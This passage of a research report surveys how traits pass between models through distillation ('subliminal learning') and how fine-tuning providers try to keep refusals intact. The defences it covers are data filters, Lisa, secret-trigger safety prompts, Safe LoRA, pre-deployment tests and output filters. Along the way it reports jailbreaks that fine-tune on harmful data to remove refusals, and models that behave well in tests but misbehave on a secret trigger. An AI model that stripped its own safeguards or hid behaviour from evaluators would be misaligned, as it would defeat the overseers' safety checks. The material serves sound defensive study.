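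Cloud's team proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that both models need the same internal structures linking a preference to small changes in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of transfer between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, using three animals in each direction. The student's preference for the chosen animal fell in four of the six tests and rose by at most 1.3 points in the others.

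Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. They trained many students on number sequences, along with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control did and, among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming it. Pythia and OLMo are families of small open research models.

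| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 points |
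| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text, so they may overstate what would happen in practice. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Random sequences that matched only those frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

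Starting from the same model as the teacher mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the students' training text had no references to the animal. Much of the signal was in the probabilities themselves, because leaving out animal names sharply reduced the effect in tests that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Starting the student from an unrelated model therefore gives some protection against a hidden fault in the teacher, but less if the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

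### What stays in the teacher's weights

A property passes to the student most reliably when the teacher's ordinary answers show it and the student sees enough of those answers. Text watermarks and PROSE's sentence patterns meet this condition, as do refusals when the training data include suitable requests. Bit strings in the weights and triggers that nobody uses do not. Natural fingerprints in the weights also don't carry over, as the SELF tests on DeepSeek's distilled models showed. Subliminal learning is the main exception, and it is strongest between copies of the same model.

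Developers can use distillation to remove knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes distilling an unlearned model into a student that starts from random weights. In tests that removed Korean or arithmetic, the students behaved like their unlearned teachers but relearned the missing material much more slowly. A student that had already been pretrained might know the subject from its own training, so the developer has to train the student from scratch.

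## What can a provider do when it runs the fine-tuning?

A company that fine-tunes a model for its customers and keeps the weights on its own servers can intervene before, during and after training, and every time the model answers a request. Its safeguards therefore don't have to survive every change an outsider might make to the weights. Microsoft says that customers of one such service can't download the models they fine-tune.

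### Screening the customer's data

Microsoft checks training files for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the problem.

Screening helps less when the customer's data are mostly harmful. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a filter that misses about 7.7% of harmful examples. With 500 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000, about 39 would get through. The fine-tuned model then gave unsafe answers to 35% of harmful requests, compared with 46% without the filter. With 4,000 harmful examples, about 300 would get through alongside the 1,000 harmless ones, and the filter reduced the rate only from 45% to 43%. The same moderation model filtered the data and graded the answers, so the experiment would have missed any kind of harm this model can't recognise.

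Filters can also reject legitimate data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean files as unsafe. Even a filter that made no mistakes would let through the ordinary instructions and borderline questions that weaken a model's refusals, so screening can't replace control over the training.

### Alternating between safety data and customer data

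The simplest control during training is to add refusals to the customer's examples. This worked well in the chemistry experiments by Minder's team, but a customer's data may also contain harmful answers, which train the model to comply instead of refuse.

Lisa keeps the two kinds of data apart. By default it trains for 100 steps on safety data, then for 900 on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. It also penalises the model for moving far from where the previous phase ended:

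safety phase: minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_last‖²

customer phase: minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_last‖²

Here w is the model's weights, w_last is their value at the end of the previous phase, f is the error on the safety data, h is the error on the customer's data, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model had only one weight, with a safety error of ½w² and a customer error of ½(w − 1)². The best value is 0 for safety and 1 for the customer. If each phase ran to completion without a penalty, the weight would alternate between 0 and 1, and the finished model would fit only the data from the last phase. With the penalty at ρ = 1, the weight would eventually alternate between 1/3 and 2/3, so neither phase would completely undo the other.

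Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, using customer data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. In the table, "unsafe" is the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

| Training method | Film reviews: unsafe | Film reviews: accuracy | Maths: unsafe | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6% | 95.0% | 52.3% | 22.1% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 43.9% | 95.2% | 48.9% | 21.5% |
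| Alternating, no penalty | 49.0% | 95.2% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Lisa | 40.2% | 94.8% | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The model gave unsafe answers 34.6% of the time even after ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews alone. The harmful examples added 17 percentage points, and Lisa prevented about two thirds of that increase with almost no loss of accuracy. On maths, though, Llama 2 lost about a fifth of its accuracy with Lisa, while Mistral 7B scored 28.0% with it and 24.3% without it, so a provider would have to measure the effect on accuracy for each model and task. Lisa added only about 8% to the training time.

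Most of the protection seems to come from keeping the model near its starting weights. With the penalty but no safety data, unsafe answers on the film-review task fell to 32.3%, but accuracy dropped to 87.3%. The safety data allow the model to move further from those weights and learn the task. A provider can also start from a model hardened with Vaccine, the group's earlier method. Combining Vaccine with Lisa gave the same rate of unsafe answers and 94.3% accuracy.

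### A secret prompt that calls up refusal

Ownership marks can use secret triggers because ordinary fine-tuning rarely disturbs them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, used the same kind of trigger to preserve refusal:

1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens.
2. It prepares 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. Each pairs a harmful request with a refusal and has the secret prompt in front of it.
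3. It adds these examples to the customer's data and fine-tunes the model.
4. Whenever the customer uses the model, the provider's software puts the secret prompt in front of the request, where the customer can't see it.

Any harmful examples in the customer's data lack the secret prompt, so the model can learn to answer harmful requests when the prompt is absent and refuse them when it is present.

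The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase. By this measure, 3.3% of attacks on the original model succeeded.

| Safety examples added to training | Secret prompt added in use? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.9% |
| 11 ordinary examples | No | 34.9% |
| 11 ordinary examples | Yes | 33.1% |
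| 11 with the secret prompt | Yes | 3.6% |
| 11 with the secret prompt | No | 26.2% |

The random text has almost no effect on a model that hasn't learned to associate it with refusal. Once the model has learned this, attacks succeed about seven times as often when the text is left out. The random text also worked better than a meaningful prompt of about the same length, which gave an attack success rate of 7.3% and would be easier for a customer to guess.

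The method was less effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it reduced the attack success rate from 75.6% to 14.9%. Ordinary safety examples reduced it only to 60.0%. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Llama 2 with a more realistic mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. It reduced the attack success rate from 72.0% to 10.6% and the summary score from 0.48 to 0.46. For database queries, the attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 6.9% and the task score from 0.95 to 0.91.

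This defence can't protect downloaded weights, because the person running the model controls its input and can leave out the secret prompt without knowing what it is or doing any more training. The provider also creates the association by adding safety examples to each fine-tuning job, and someone training a downloaded model has no reason to add them. Users can't avoid an ownership trigger by leaving it out, because the owner supplies it when checking a suspect model. Refusal would need the trigger in front of every request, including those from people who want to remove the refusals.

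Researchers have continued to look for helpful uses of triggers, and *Backdoor4Good* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing them.

### Limiting what the update can change

A provider can also restrict how the customer's training changes the weights. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, based their restriction on the difference between a model's chat version and its base version, which hasn't had chat or safety training. For each layer, they calculate

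V = W_chat − W_base  and  C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Let ΔW be the change the customer's LoRA training made to that layer. The software compares ΔW with CΔW, which lies within the directions that chat training changed. If their cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold, the software replaces ΔW with CΔW. The method needs no extra data or training, but V includes everything the model learned from chat training, not just how to refuse.

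C can also shrink the update. Along each main direction of V, it multiplies the update by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the corresponding singular value. Some of the protection may therefore come from partly cancelling the customer's training.

Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with ordinary safety examples and with the secret prompt. They used about ten safety examples for each of the last two methods. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B didn't refuse.

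| Customer's data | No defence | Safety examples | Secret prompt | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| About 50,000 Alpaca instructions | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 6.7% |

Safe LoRA's biggest advantage was on Alpaca, where ten safety examples made up only 0.02% of the data. Using more safety examples would have been a fairer test of the other methods. The refusal-phrase count also exaggerates the danger here, because the undefended model's answers averaged only 2.25 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Safe LoRA reduced that average to 1.09.

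The loss in task performance depended on how many layers Safe LoRA changed. In the dialogue test, it changed about 11% of Llama 2's LoRA layers, and the score for summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. It had to change about 35% of the LoRA layers in Llama 3 8B. When the customer data for that model were entirely harmless, Safe LoRA lowered the score from 49.0% to 47.6% and barely improved safety.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples alone, then applied the restriction to every LoRA layer. The model's attack success rate returned to exactly its original value, and its conversation score was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before fine-tuning. The method had probably undone most of the training. That is a good outcome when all the data are harmful, but a paying customer with a legitimate task wouldn't accept losing most of the training.

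Other methods apply the restriction during training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) requires the model to keep its existing behaviour on harmful prompts while it improves at the customer's task. Du's team penalised movement along the refusal direction, which barely reduced performance on reasoning tasks but only partly preserved refusal.

### Testing and repairing the finished model

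OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test that every customised model must pass before anyone can use it. The company checks the model in 13 categories, such as self-harm instructions, threats and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. The customer receives a list of the failed categories. None of the 13 categories is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, although the one on illegal acts could include some requests about them.

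A borderline result may need more than one test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) uses 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to examine how safety scores vary with the random seed and the randomness of the model's answers. More fundamentally, Qi and colleagues found that a model can behave well throughout a test and misbehave only when it receives a secret trigger.

If a model fails the safety test, the provider can repair it before the customer uses it. The provider can use Safe LoRA, which works on finished updates, or merge selected layers, as *SafeMERGE* (2025) does. It could also train the model briefly on refusals, as Guo's team did. That training restored refusal more easily than general ability, so a repaired model can pass the safety test and still perform its task worse than the original.

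Training the repair as a separate LoRA addition may limit further damage. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how much safety training overlapped with the main directions of a model's weights. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, where 0 means none. LoRA also shifted the model's internal activity less on harmless inputs, even though it changed the weights more.

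### Filtering requests and answers

The provider can still block harmful text after a model has passed its tests. By default, Microsoft filters both the requests to its text models and their answers, and customers can adjust the filters for each deployment. These filters work even when fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals, because they run as separate software.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that checking training data or requests one at a time has basic limits, because items that are each harmless can together convey something dangerous. Davies and colleagues therefore call for stronger safeguards. A provider could respond by examining a customer's whole dataset, or many of their requests together, but it would then have to keep and analyse more of its customers' data, which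 hospitals and law firms may be reluctant to allow.

### What the main providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its published timeline, organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and those without recent activity lost access in July. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with customers' versions of them, will shut down eight days later. OpenAI doesn't give safety as a reason in the timeline, but the closure shows that a host can retire every customised copy of a model on a single date.

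Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In April, Microsoft (2026) made training for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, available in more regions and at lower prices. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite among the models customers can train.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can train Google's Gemini models. The training uses small additions to the model, and customers can choose to evaluate the results, but the guide doesn't describe a mandatory safety test like OpenAI's. Google may run checks that the guide doesn't mention, but customers can't assume that every provider tests a customised model before deployment.

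Some services fine-tune open-weight models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Gemma 4, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises training models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own". These providers may have much less control, because anyone they turn away can download the original model and train it elsewhere.

If a customer takes the finished weights, the provider's filters and secret prompt stop working, and the provider can no longer withdraw or repair the model. The effects of Lisa, Safe LoRA or a repair remain in the weights, but the customer doesn't have to use those methods in the next round of training.
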